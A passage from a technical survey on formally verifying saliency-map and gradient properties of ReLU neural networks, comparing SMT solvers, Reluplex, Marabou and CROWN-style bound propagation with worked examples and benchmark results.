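A solver can find a counterexample by luck. If it starts with both neurons active, it finds a counterexample to the previous section's claim that $|g_1| > |g_2|$ implies class A in the first combination it tries. Luck helps much less with a proof, because the conflicts the solver finds must together rule out every combination.

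Solving time also grows with the set of permitted inputs. The robustness tests in *Reluplex* show that the increase can be steep even for a specialised solver. For one input to an aircraft network, proving that the label stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01. It took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each value could change by up to 0.1. A saliency-robustness claim often covers the full range of every input.

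#### Exact arithmetic

Even simple weights are long when written as exact fractions. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728. Each pivot multiplies and divides fractions like this, so the numerators and denominators get longer as the search continues. *Reluplex* reports that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and a large network can require millions of pivots.

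Neural networks also make each pivot slow. Formulas from program verification, a major use of SMT solvers, consist mostly of short inequalities such as $x \le y + 1$. In a fully connected layer from 784 pixels to 48 neurons, however, every equation contains all 784 pixels, so a pivot that removes one pixel from the other equations can change all 48 rows.

Rounding the weights to three decimal places would keep the fractions shorter, but the proof would then be about the rounded network. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. It checks the accumulated rounding error at intervals and rebuilds the table when the error gets too large, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

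### What the gradient adds

A condition on the saliency map gives the solver more to work with, but the information often comes late. In the example network, $v_1$ is 0 or 2 and $v_2$ is 0 or 1. With both gates open, interval arithmetic gives

$$0 \le g_1 \le 3, \qquad -2 \le g_2 \le 1.$$

These ranges don't settle whether $|g_1| > |g_2|$. They allow the map (3, 0), which meets the condition, and the map (0, 1), which doesn't, though neither occurs in the network. Once simplex has limits on $v_1$ and $v_2$, it excludes both maps, because the two derivatives depend on the same two gates. But it still allows (1.5, −0.5), which is halfway between the maps of two patterns and also meets the condition. Only a case split can show which of the network's real maps meet the condition.

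The ranges widen as the backward pass moves down through the layers. Suppose a layer has 48 neurons, the derivative $v$ of each lies between −1 and 1, and all weights have magnitude 0.1. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of −4.8 to 4.8 for each derivative one layer down, and about −23 to 23 after another layer of the same kind. The real derivatives may be much smaller, because positive and negative terms cancel.

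Sums of many small terms also lead to conflicts that involve many gates. Suppose a pixel's derivative is the sum of 48 contributions, one per neuron. Depending on the neuron's gate, half of the contributions are either 0 or 0.1, and the other half are either 0 or −0.1. The query requires a derivative of at least 0.5. Before any gate is fixed, the upper limit is 2.4, and fixing a gate lowers it by at most 0.1. The solver must therefore fix at least 20 gates before it can reject a combination for violating this condition, and each such conflict excludes at most about one combination in a million.

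In a deep network, the forward and backward passes also call for different orders of case splits. As the solver fixes gates, the forward pass becomes exact from the first layer up, and the backward pass from the last layer down. A solver that starts with the first layer can check whether some input produces the gates it has fixed, but it gets little information about the gradient. If it starts with the last layer, it gets exact derivatives there, but it can't yet check whether any input produces those gates. The solver has to fix most gates before both passes are informative.

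A strict saliency condition can shorten the search. In the five-step example, the condition $g_1 \le 0.5$ eliminated three of the four patterns without using the logits. How often this happens in trained networks is an open question, because the tests of general solvers described below used formulas with no backward pass. Those tests therefore give only indirect evidence of how hard saliency queries are.

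### NP-completeness

*Reluplex* proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. ReLU verification is in NP because running the network on a proposed input shows whether that input violates the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

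The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", each with three terms, and the question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of $x$ is $1 - x$. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

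The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values, so with $m$ clauses it reaches $m$ exactly when every clause holds. Deciding whether the output can reach $m$ is therefore the same as solving the puzzle. Since the network's inputs are real numbers, the construction needs a few more ReLUs to keep each input close to 0 or 1.

The result extends to saliency queries. An ordinary query about labels is a saliency query whose saliency condition every possible map meets, so saliency queries are at least as hard in general. They remain in NP, because one forward and one backward pass are enough to check a witness.

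NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every ReLU query in time polynomial in the size of the network, but queries on a particular trained network may still be easy. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on images would produce similar networks. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers regularly handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. In networks with few inputs, far fewer than $2^n$ activation patterns occur.

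The theorem also applies to every solver, including specialised ones, so it can't explain why general solvers do worse on the same network.

### Early tests

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella tried SMT solvers on neural networks in 2010 and 2012. They replaced the networks' sigmoids with piecewise linear approximations and passed the problem to existing solvers. When a solver found a counterexample that only the approximation allowed, they refined the approximation. According to *Reluplex*, their method could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

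In 2017, *Reluplex* compared several solvers on two of its aircraft networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The eight queries were simple checks of whether a certain output could reach a given value, and the correct answer was always yes. The time limit was four hours.

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (predecessor of cvc5) | General SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
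| Z3 | General SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | General SMT | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | General SMT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | Mixed-integer | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU constraints | 8 of 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

The paper attributes the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, so its results help separate the two causes. Its logs show that it was fast whenever it could answer without a case split and timed out whenever it needed one, so exact arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Reluplex postpones case splits and avoids many of them.

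The comparison was somewhat unfair to Gurobi, though, because its big-M constraints used the same very large constant for every neuron instead of the tighter bounds that make this encoding useful. The result is also nearly a decade old, and solvers and computers have improved since. But the queries were easier than a saliency proof for an image classifier, because the networks had only five inputs and every query was satisfiable.

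In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) looked for the point at which Z3 fails. They searched for inputs that would reveal whether someone had tampered with a network's weights, using small classifiers that distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs in 14 × 14 pixel images. They first gave Z3 the whole formula. Then they recorded how often each neuron was active on the training images, fixed every gate to its more common value, and asked Z3 for a solution. If it didn't find one within 20 seconds, they released the gate whose values were most evenly split and tried again.

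| ReLUs | Hidden layers | Z3 on the whole formula | Z3 with gates fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30, 20, 10 | 71 s | 111 s |
| 80 | 40, 20, 20 | Out of resources | 65 s |
| 90 | 50, 30, 10 | Solved | 264 s |
| 100 | 50, 30, 20 | Out of resources | 230 s |
| 120 | 60, 40, 20 | Out of resources | 36 s |
| 180 | 90, 60, 30 | Out of resources | Out of resources |

The number of ReLUs alone doesn't predict whether Z3 can solve the whole formula. Z3 solved it for 90 ReLUs but not for 80, and Docena and colleagues note that larger layers near the output caused the most trouble. The formula's length wasn't the main obstacle, because the file for 180 ReLUs was less than four times as long as the one for 60.

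Fixing the gates first works well when a witness exists and its activation pattern resembles those of the training images. If no witness exists, this method can't shorten the proof, because every attempt fails until all the gates are free again, and Z3 then has to solve the original formula. These formulas were also nonlinear because both the input and the changes to the weights were unknown, so a linear formula for the same network might be easier to solve.

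### An MNIST network with 32 neurons

*Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) used an SMT solver to produce saliency maps. The goal was to find the smallest set of pixels in an image that would preserve the network's prediction if all the other pixels were set to zero. Each pixel had a mask variable that could be 0 or 1. The formula multiplied the image by the mask, passed the result through the network, and required the output for the correct digit to exceed the other nine. Z3, an SMT solver that can also optimise, minimised the number of pixels kept.

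On an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and ten sigmoid outputs, Z3 solved the problem for 41 of 100 randomly chosen images and returned "unknown" for the other 59. In a test reported in an appendix, with a time limit of 60 minutes, Z3 solved it for 34 of 100 images and took about 36 minutes on average for each success. It succeeded on 8 of the 14 images of a 1, but on none of the 8 images of a 0 or the 11 images of a 3.

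These numbers are weak evidence of how a gradient query would perform on the same network. The formula contained no derivatives, and the input image was fixed. The unknowns were up to 784 binary mask variables, far more than the 32 gates. Finding the smallest mask is also harder than finding any mask that works, because the solver must prove that no smaller one exists. The sigmoid outputs may have added to the difficulty. Sahoo and colleagues describe the full encoding as nonlinear, although comparing the logits would have avoided the exponentials.

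To handle larger networks, they left most of the network out of the formula. Their method, called SMUG, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and use integrated gradients to score how much each first-layer neuron contributes to the prediction.
2. Select the $k$ neurons with the highest positive scores.
3. Ask Z3 for the smallest mask that keeps the weighted input of each selected neuron above a fraction $\gamma$ of its original value.
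4. Give each remaining pixel the total score of the selected neurons that receive it.

The weighted inputs in the first layer are linear in the mask, so this formula has no ReLU cases. Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v1, a deep image classifier, using 3,304 photographs from ImageNet. They set $k$ to 3,000. They also set $\gamma$ to 0, so the selected neurons only had to stay active. They used one mask variable for each 4 × 4 block of pixels, or 3,136 variables for a 224 × 224 image. Even with these simplifications, solving the formula was too slow when they selected every first-layer neuron with a positive score.

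The solver's masks covered 17.7% of the image on average, while keeping every pixel connected to the selected neurons would have covered 43.3%. Both versions scored about equally well on a measure that rewards compact regions the classifier can still recognise, so the solver removed many pixels that the explanation didn't need.

But SMUG doesn't guarantee that Inception-v1 assigns the masked image the same label. The solver proves that no smaller mask keeps the selected neurons active, but the formula never passes the masked image through the deeper layers, which affect the calculation only through the scores for the original image. So the fact that SMUG runs on a large network doesn't mean that an SMT solver can verify one.

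### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests show that the size of the network matters less when the query fixes the input. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues used OpenSMT2, a general solver for linear real arithmetic. They fixed every pixel to its value in an image with a known label and had the solver prove that the network couldn't assign another label. Craig interpolation then extracted from the proof a larger region of inputs that must also get this label. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs, this took about 10 seconds per image.

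The next step was to simplify the description of the region by removing constraints that the proof didn't need. One version of the interpolation method never enlarges the region, so the description still covered only the original image, and simplifying it added about a second. The other versions produced larger regions, and the solver couldn't finish simplifying their descriptions for 50 images within two hours. Both cases used the same network and differed only in how much the input could vary.

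A solver can fail on a deep network even when the input is fixed. In 2026, Kolárik and colleagues repeated the exercise with OpenSMT on networks with 50 ReLUs per hidden layer and up to 14 hidden layers. For the image data, which were MNIST digits, traffic signs and small colour photographs from CIFAR10, the time limits were 10 to 15 minutes per image. With the plain encoding, the solver ran out of time on every input once the networks had more than a few layers. Running the network once would have shown the label in a fraction of a second, but the solver had to produce a logical proof. Kolárik and colleagues blame the encoding, which gives the solver no information about the order of the layers or how the network behaves on the image. A general solver may therefore guess the states of gates deep in the network before it has worked out the values that determine them.

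They tried three remedies:

- **Guiding:** The solver tries the gates in layer order, starting with the values they have for the given image. The formula's meaning doesn't change. This was much faster than the plain encoding, and Kolárik and colleagues report speedups of several orders of magnitude from guidance in both Z3 and OpenSMT.
- **Fixing:** Every gate keeps its value from the image, and the final explanation covers only inputs with the same activation pattern. This was the fastest method on the traffic signs and on two medical datasets.
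- **A mixture:** The solver fixes most gates but leaves open those that differ between the image and a slightly altered copy with another label. This was usually the fastest or second-fastest method.

Fixing every gate removes all the ReLU case splits, leaving only the choice of which other label the network might output. Even so, OpenSMT timed out on the deeper MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to its simplex algorithm, which came close to its worst case. This is the clearest evidence that linear arithmetic can be a bottleneck even without ReLU case splits.

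A saliency-robustness query doesn't include an image that could supply the gate values. One could take them from a training image whose saliency map nearly meets the condition, which might help the solver find a witness. To prove that no witness exists, the solver would still have to rule out every other combination of gate values.

Tools that verify a network's program code, including its rounding, have a similar size limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the best of these tools reach their limit at 64 to 512 neurons. They solve a different problem from solvers for linear real arithmetic, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

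### Using more computers

Le also ran into scalability problems as the networks grew, so the 2024 thesis covers work on a distributed SMT solver, which spreads one query over many computers.

*Partitioning Strategies for Distributed SMT Solving* (2023), which tests such methods in cvc5, distinguishes two ways to spread SMT solving across computers. One is a portfolio, which runs different solvers, or differently configured copies of one solver, on the whole problem and takes the first answer. This often helps because small changes in the order of decisions can greatly change the solving time. But a portfolio can never be faster than its best member working alone, so beyond some point extra computers don't help.

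The alternative is to divide the problem among many computers. For a ReLU network, one could choose ten gates and give each of 1,024 computers a different combination of their values. The property holds if every computer returns "unsat". But in a network with 300 unstable neurons, each computer would still have 290 gates to decide, and doubling the number of computers fixes only one more gate. The parts may also differ greatly in difficulty, in which case most of the computers finish early and wait for the slowest.

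Dividing the work is more effective when fixing one gate determines many others, which requires good bounds on the neurons. The SAT engine does not need to be replaced. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes NeuralSAT, which keeps the DPLL(T) design and clause learning of a solver like Z3, but whose theory solver detects contradictions using approximations designed for neural networks.

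## Combining neural network verifiers with bounds on the gradient

A general SMT solver can deduce little about a ReLU network until it has fixed most of the gates. Verifiers designed for neural networks either postpone fixing the gates or compute bounds that make fixing many of them unnecessary. A saliency query needs the same reduction in work in the backward pass, where the usual techniques work less well.

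### Repairing a ReLU instead of splitting on it

*Reluplex* adds the constraint ReLU(z, h), which is true exactly when $h = \max(0, z)$, to the solver's language. Simplex allows variables to be outside their bounds until it corrects them. Reluplex extends this to ReLUs by allowing $z$ and $h$ to violate the constraint temporarily and later changing one to match the other.

Suppose the solver has to find an input to the two-neuron example network with $A \ge 0.6$. The search could go like this:

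1. Start at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. Then $z_1 = 0$, $z_2 = -1$ and both neurons output 0, so $A = 0$, which is too small.
2. Since $A = 2h_1 + h_2$, raising $h_1$ to 0.3 brings $A$ to 0.6. But $z_1$ is still 0, so the first ReLU is broken.
3. Raise $x_1$ to 0.3, which makes $z_1 = 0.3$ and repairs the ReLU. The second neuron's weighted input becomes −0.7, so its output of 0 is still correct.

Every constraint now holds, and (0.3, 0) is a witness. The solver found it without a case split.

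If the repairs keep undoing one another, Reluplex uses a case split. Many ReLUs never need a split, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more in the paper's experiments. The solver proved, for example, that aircraft collision-avoidance networks output "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also accepts other piecewise linear constraints, such as maxima, absolute values and disjunctions of linear inequalities. The disjunctions matter for saliency queries because they can express the two cases of a backward gate.

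### Bounding neurons with linear functions

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on every neuron without deciding any gates. Interval arithmetic does this crudely, because it ignores the fact that different neurons depend on the same inputs. CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of this by bounding each neuron with linear functions. If an unstable neuron's weighted input lies between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, then

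$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{\overline{z}\,(z - \underline{z})}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The upper limit is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Stable neurons are already linear and need no approximation.

CROWN finds an upper bound for a neuron deep in the network by working back towards the inputs. It replaces each output in the layer below with its linear upper bound if the output has a positive coefficient, and with its linear lower bound if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then takes the maximum of the resulting linear function over the permitted inputs.

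Take the third neuron of the three-neuron network, with $z_3 = 2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$. Over the whole input square, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1 \le (z_1 + 1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (z_2 + 1)/2$. Substituting gives

$$z_3 \;\le\; (x_1 - x_2 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - 0.5 \;=\; 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5 \;\le\; 2.$$

The true maximum is 1.5, and interval arithmetic gives 2.5.

The value of $\alpha$ affects how tight the bounds are. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes α,β-CROWN, a verifier that tunes the bounds by gradient ascent. The verifier runs on GPUs, which can bound many neurons and subproblems at once.

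### Branch-and-bound

When bounds are too loose to settle a query, branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases, computes new bounds for each, and splits again only where the bounds remain inconclusive. This can avoid trying every activation pattern, because one bound can settle a case in which many gates are not yet fixed.

The choice of neuron matters. In the calculation above, splitting on the first neuron doesn't help, because the limit on $z_3$ is still 2 in the case where that neuron is active. Splitting on the second neuron gives the exact maximum:

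- If the second neuron is active, $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and the limit becomes $2x_1 - 0.5 \le 1.5$.
- If it is inactive, $h_2 = 0$ and the limit becomes $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 \le 1.5$.

Some verifiers divide the input space instead, usually by halving the range of one input. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) shows that this can work poorly, using a network that computes the larger of two inputs $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, y - x)$. The output can't exceed 1, but linear bounds give an upper bound of 1.5. However often a verifier halves the range of $x$, a strip near $x = 1$ remains in which the second neuron is unstable and the upper bound is above 1.

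Cutting the square along the line $y = x$ makes the second neuron stable on both sides, and the proof needs only these two cases. Hjort and Rezine built a tool that makes such cuts. On the aircraft networks, it needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than an established tool that halves input ranges.

The direction of the cut matters even more for a saliency map. In the two-neuron example, the gradient jumps at the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, so any box that the diagonal passes through, however small, contains inputs with two different maps. Halving input ranges therefore never determines the gradient near the diagonal, whereas splitting on the first neuron separates the two maps immediately.

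### Why the backward gate is not a ReLU constraint

In the forward pass, $h$ depends only on $z$ and changes gradually, whereas $v = \delta u$ in the backward pass depends on the sign of $z$ and the value of $u$, and can jump. Suppose the third neuron of the three-neuron network is active, so that $u_1 = 6$. As $z_1$ rises through 0, $h_1$ increases gradually from 0, but $v_1$ jumps from 0 to 6. Encoding the backward step as ReLU($u_1$, $v_1$) would be wrong, because the sign of $u_1$, rather than that of $z_1$, would then determine whether the derivative passes through.

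The jump also makes repairs harder. If $v_1$ is 5 when $u_1$ is 6, the solver must change $v_1$ to 0 or 6, and the right choice depends on $z_1$, which belongs to another part of the formula. Marabou can encode the two cases correctly as a disjunction, but the disjunction restricts $v_1$ very little until the solver picks a case or has bounds on $u_1$.

Only the step from $z$ to $\delta$ causes the jump. Once $\delta$ is known to be 0 or 1, two ordinary ReLUs can compute the product. If $u$ lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

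$$v = \max(0,\, u - M(1-\delta)) - \max(0,\, -u - M(1-\delta)).$$

With $\delta = 1$ this equals $u$, and with $\delta = 0$ both terms are 0. A steep ramp can stand in for the step:

$$\delta \approx \max(0,\, z/\tau) - \max(0,\, z/\tau - 1)$$

The ramp equals the ReLU's derivative when a neuron's weighted input $z$ satisfies $z \le 0$ or $z \ge \tau$. Replacing the derivative with this ramp turns the backward pass into additional network layers that any ReLU verifier accepts, with four extra ReLUs per neuron. But a proof about this larger network doesn't cover inputs for which some neuron's $z$ lies between 0 and $\tau$. Making $\tau$ smaller narrows this range but makes the ramp steeper, which loosens the linear bounds around it.

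Moving part of a property into the network is common. Competition tools read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file, which describes conditions on inputs and outputs. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* has a condition that relates the output to the input, so its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Another, on electrical power grids, needs trigonometric functions that VNN-LIB doesn't support, so the network computes them.

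### When bounds settle the gradient

A backward gate causes no trouble if its neuron is stable. Restrict the inputs of the two-neuron network to $x_1 \ge 0.9$ and $0.2 \le x_2 \le 0.8$. Interval arithmetic gives

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0.1,$$

so both neurons are always active. The gradient of logit A is therefore exactly (3, −1) on the whole box, with no case split. Logit A equals $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$, which is at least 0.9, so every input in the box gets class A.

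The rest of the strip $x_1 \ge 0.9$ has unstable neurons, but the proof works without determining whether they are active. For $x_2 \le 0.2$, the first neuron's weighted input is at least 0.7, so logit A is at least 1.4 whether or not the second neuron is active. For $x_2 \ge 0.8$, the second neuron's weighted input and logit A are both at least 0.7. Interval arithmetic on three boxes therefore proves the restricted claim that $|g_1| > |g_2|$ implies class A.

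In a saliency-robustness query, bounds can close a case by showing that the network assigns the required label $\ell$ to every input in the case, as they did here. They can also close it by showing that no input in the case has a saliency map that meets the condition. For instance, if the query requires $g_1 \ge 4$, the bound $g_1 \le 3$ closes the case.

### Bounds through the backward pass

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended CROWN-style bounds to the gradient in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They wanted an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which here means the largest sum of absolute derivatives of any one logit near a given image. They treated backpropagation as a second computation attached to the network and propagated linear bounds through both.

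The forward bounds come first and show which neurons are stable. For these, the backward step is simply $v = u$ or $v = 0$. For an unstable neuron, the method lets $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1 and bounds $v$ in terms of $u$. If $u$ is never negative, then $0 \le v \le u$, and if it is never positive, then $u \le v \le 0$. If $u$ can have either sign and lies between $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$, the limits are

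$$\frac{-\underline{u}\,(u - \overline{u})}{\overline{u} - \underline{u}} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{\overline{u}\,(u - \underline{u})}{\overline{u} - \underline{u}}.$$

When $u$ ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, for example, $v$ lies between $(u - 1.5)/2$ and $(u + 1.5)/2$. These limits are 1.5 apart for every $u$. RecurJac, an earlier method for bounding gradients, uses the constant limits −1.5 and 1.5 in this case, which are 3 apart. Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear limits on $v$ in terms of $u$ are tighter than theirs.

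Linear bounds help most when contributions to a derivative cancel. In the three-neuron network, let $x_1$ range from 0.6 to 0.7 and $x_2$ from 0.45 to 0.5. The first two neurons are always active there, but $z_3$ ranges from −0.2 to 0.15, so the third neuron is unstable and $v_3$ lies between 0 and 3. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is

$$g_2 = -v_1 + v_2 = -2v_3 + v_3 = -v_3.$$

Linear propagation keeps the dependence on $v_3$ and gives $-3 \le g_2 \le 0$. This proves that raising $x_2$ never raises the logit in this box, even though the third gate is undecided. Interval arithmetic bounds $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately and gives $-6 \le g_2 \le 3$, which doesn't determine the sign of $g_2$.

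#### Splitting to tighten the bounds

If time allows, the method tightens the result by branch-and-bound. It repeatedly takes the case with the loosest bound and splits it on the neuron with the highest score. The score combines how loose the neuron's backward limits are with how strongly the neuron affects the final bound.

A split fixes the chosen neuron's gate but leaves the stored bounds on the other neurons unchanged. The method can therefore keep combinations of gates that no input produces. In the two-neuron network with $x_1 \ge 0.9$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, either neuron can be inactive, but not both at once, because that would require $x_1 \le 0.5$. The true derivative $g_1$ is therefore at least 1. The method still allows the pattern with both gates off, so it proves only that $g_1$ is at least 0. This bound is correct but loose, and a solver that checks the linear inequalities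 for each pattern would tighten it.

#### How tight the bounds are

Shi and colleagues could compare their bound with the true value on a small fully connected network with 32 neurons per hidden layer. The exact mixed-integer method of Jordan and Dimakis found the true value, 12.13, in 16 seconds, while bound propagation without splitting gave a bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds. With 64 neurons per layer, the exact method had only reached an upper bound of 102.64 after 1,000 seconds, while bound propagation gave 17.45 in about 6 seconds.

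For larger image classifiers, they averaged the bounds over 100 test images. The simplest comparison method multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. All the numbers are upper bounds, so lower is better.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac bounds | Shi and colleagues, no splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
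| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | – |

The new bounds are the tightest in every row, but not necessarily tight enough for a saliency query. The limit of 397 for the fully connected MNIST network allows an average absolute derivative of about 0.5 per pixel, and the limit for the larger CIFAR-10 network allows about 340. Nobody knows the exact values for these networks, so it is unclear how much of these averages comes from real sensitivity and how much from loose bounds. Splitting on the convolutional MNIST network lowered the limit by less than 1% in the 60 seconds allowed, presumably because too many neurons were unstable for the number of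 splits it could make.

The method did better at proving the sign of a derivative. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict high income from census data and took 100 people from the test set. For each person, they varied one feature over its full range, kept the others fixed, and tried to prove that the derivative with respect to that feature stays positive. They succeeded for 98% of the people when they varied hours worked per week, 58% for education, 40% for age, 7% for capital losses and 5% for capital gains. RecurJac's bounds succeeded for 95%, 55%, 32%, 4% and 0%, respectively. For the remaining people, bounds alone can't show whether the derivative changes sign or the bounds are too loose to prove that it doesn't.

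### Marabou and CROWN together

Bound propagation is fast but can end without an answer. An exact solver can always decide the query given enough time, but it is slow when many gates are open. One way to combine them on a saliency-robustness query is as follows:

1. Run CROWN over the permitted inputs to find the stable neurons, and replace their gates with constants in both passes.
2. Bound the logits and the gradient. Stop if the bounds prove the label or rule out the saliency condition.
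3. Otherwise, give Marabou the remaining gates as ReLU constraints and disjunctions, along with all the bounds.
4. If Marabou returns a witness, run the network on it and check the label and the saliency map.

Le and colleagues also paired Marabou with CROWN, though they may divide the work between the two tools differently. In their abstract, they call the vanilla gradient "surprisingly effective as a certification for the predicted output" on their synthetic data and MNIST, but give no figures there.

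The finding doesn't follow mathematically from how ReLU networks work. Within a linear region, the logit is $g \cdot x + \beta$, so the saliency map gives the logit's rate of change but not its value. In the two-neuron network, for instance, inputs with the map (3, −1) can belong to either class. If a map does guarantee a label on MNIST, either training has produced a network in which inputs with that map also have a high enough logit, or the condition and the permitted inputs exclude the exceptions.

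The strength of the evidence depends on how many queries ended in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and on how many inputs met each condition. A very narrow condition leaves few activation patterns to check, so a proof is easier to get but less informative. Even a high success rate on synthetic data and 28 × 28 digits would be weak evidence about networks for photographs, which are larger and have much looser gradient bounds.

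In the thesis behind this work, Le argues that we should expect existing tools to do poorly on a new kind of property, or not to work at all, and that such properties lead developers to improve the tools. Le also proposes using verification to compare explanation methods, by checking which kind of saliency map more often comes with a proof about the label instead of judging by eye which maps look more sensible.

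### The scale of current verifiers

Verifiers for ordinary properties handle much larger networks. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs them on standard cloud hardware with a time limit for each query. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* covers 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, which propagates sets of possible values through the network. Marabou was not among the seven. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year's competition in Lisbon, which again used standard file formats and cloud hardware.

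The table shows some of the 2025 benchmarks. Parameters are the network's weights and biases.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
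| VGGNet16 photograph classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks the tools were tested on, and a tool may have solved only some of the queries for each. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. Some VGGNet16 queries change a single pixel, while others change every pixel. The vision transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers because larger ones would be too hard to verify, and it allows each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.

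Not every tool in the competition gives a proof. SobolBox, which came seventh, samples inputs and searches for violations. If it finds none, it can return "unsat" with high confidence, but its developer calls that result unsound, meaning that it can be wrong.

Some of the benchmarks test properties closely related to gradients. One includes monotonicity queries, which a verifier can check by comparing the outputs for two inputs, without computing a derivative. Most saliency conditions cannot be checked this way, because they concern the size or ranking of derivatives at a single input.

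A verifier that succeeds on robustness queries may still fail on gradient queries, even for the same network and neighbourhood, because tighter bounds help the forward and backward passes differently. Halving the range of an unstable neuron's weighted input also halves the uncertainty in its output, but its derivative could still be either 0 or $u$ until the neuron becomes stable. When checking robustness, a verifier can ignore hundreds of neurons whose weighted inputs stay close to zero, but to answer a saliency query it may have to decide whether each one is active.

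## Checking one linear region at a time

An SMT solver or a branch-and-bound verifier starts with a problem that covers every activation pattern and tries to eliminate many patterns at once. The alternative is to pick one pattern, check the property on the region of inputs that share it, and then move to a neighbouring region. Each check is easy because the gradient is a known vector and the region is a known polytope, but there can be a great many regions.

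### What a fixed pattern simplifies

Once the activation pattern is fixed, the gradient is constant, so the saliency condition has no unknowns. A program computes the gradient once by backpropagation and tests whether it meets the condition. The condition doesn't have to be linear, so a condition on an L2 distance is no harder to check than one on a sign.

If the gradient fails the condition, a saliency-robustness claim does not apply to this region and the program can move on. If the gradient meets it, every input in the region must get the label $\ell$. To check this, the program minimises $S_\ell - S_j$ over the polytope for each other class $j$. The logits are linear in the region, so each minimisation is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. An MNIST region needs at most nine.

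Take the two-neuron example network and the claim that $|g_1| > |g_2|$ implies class A. The search could go like this:

1. Start at (0.6, 0.2), where only the first neuron is active. The gradient of logit A is (2, −2), which doesn't meet the condition.
2. Switch on the second neuron. The gradient becomes (3, −1), which does meet it, so the label needs checking.
3. Minimise logit A, which is now $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$, over the region where both neurons are active. The minimum is 0, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). Logit B is 0.5, so the claim is false.

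At the corner, both weighted inputs are 0 and both neurons count as inactive, so the corner is not a counterexample. Linear programs include the boundary of the polytope, so the solution must be moved slightly inside to get a real counterexample such as (0.55, 0.5).

For the restricted claim, with $x_1 \ge 0.9$, the linear program in step 3 gives a minimum of 0.8, which proves the claim.

### Moving to a neighbouring region

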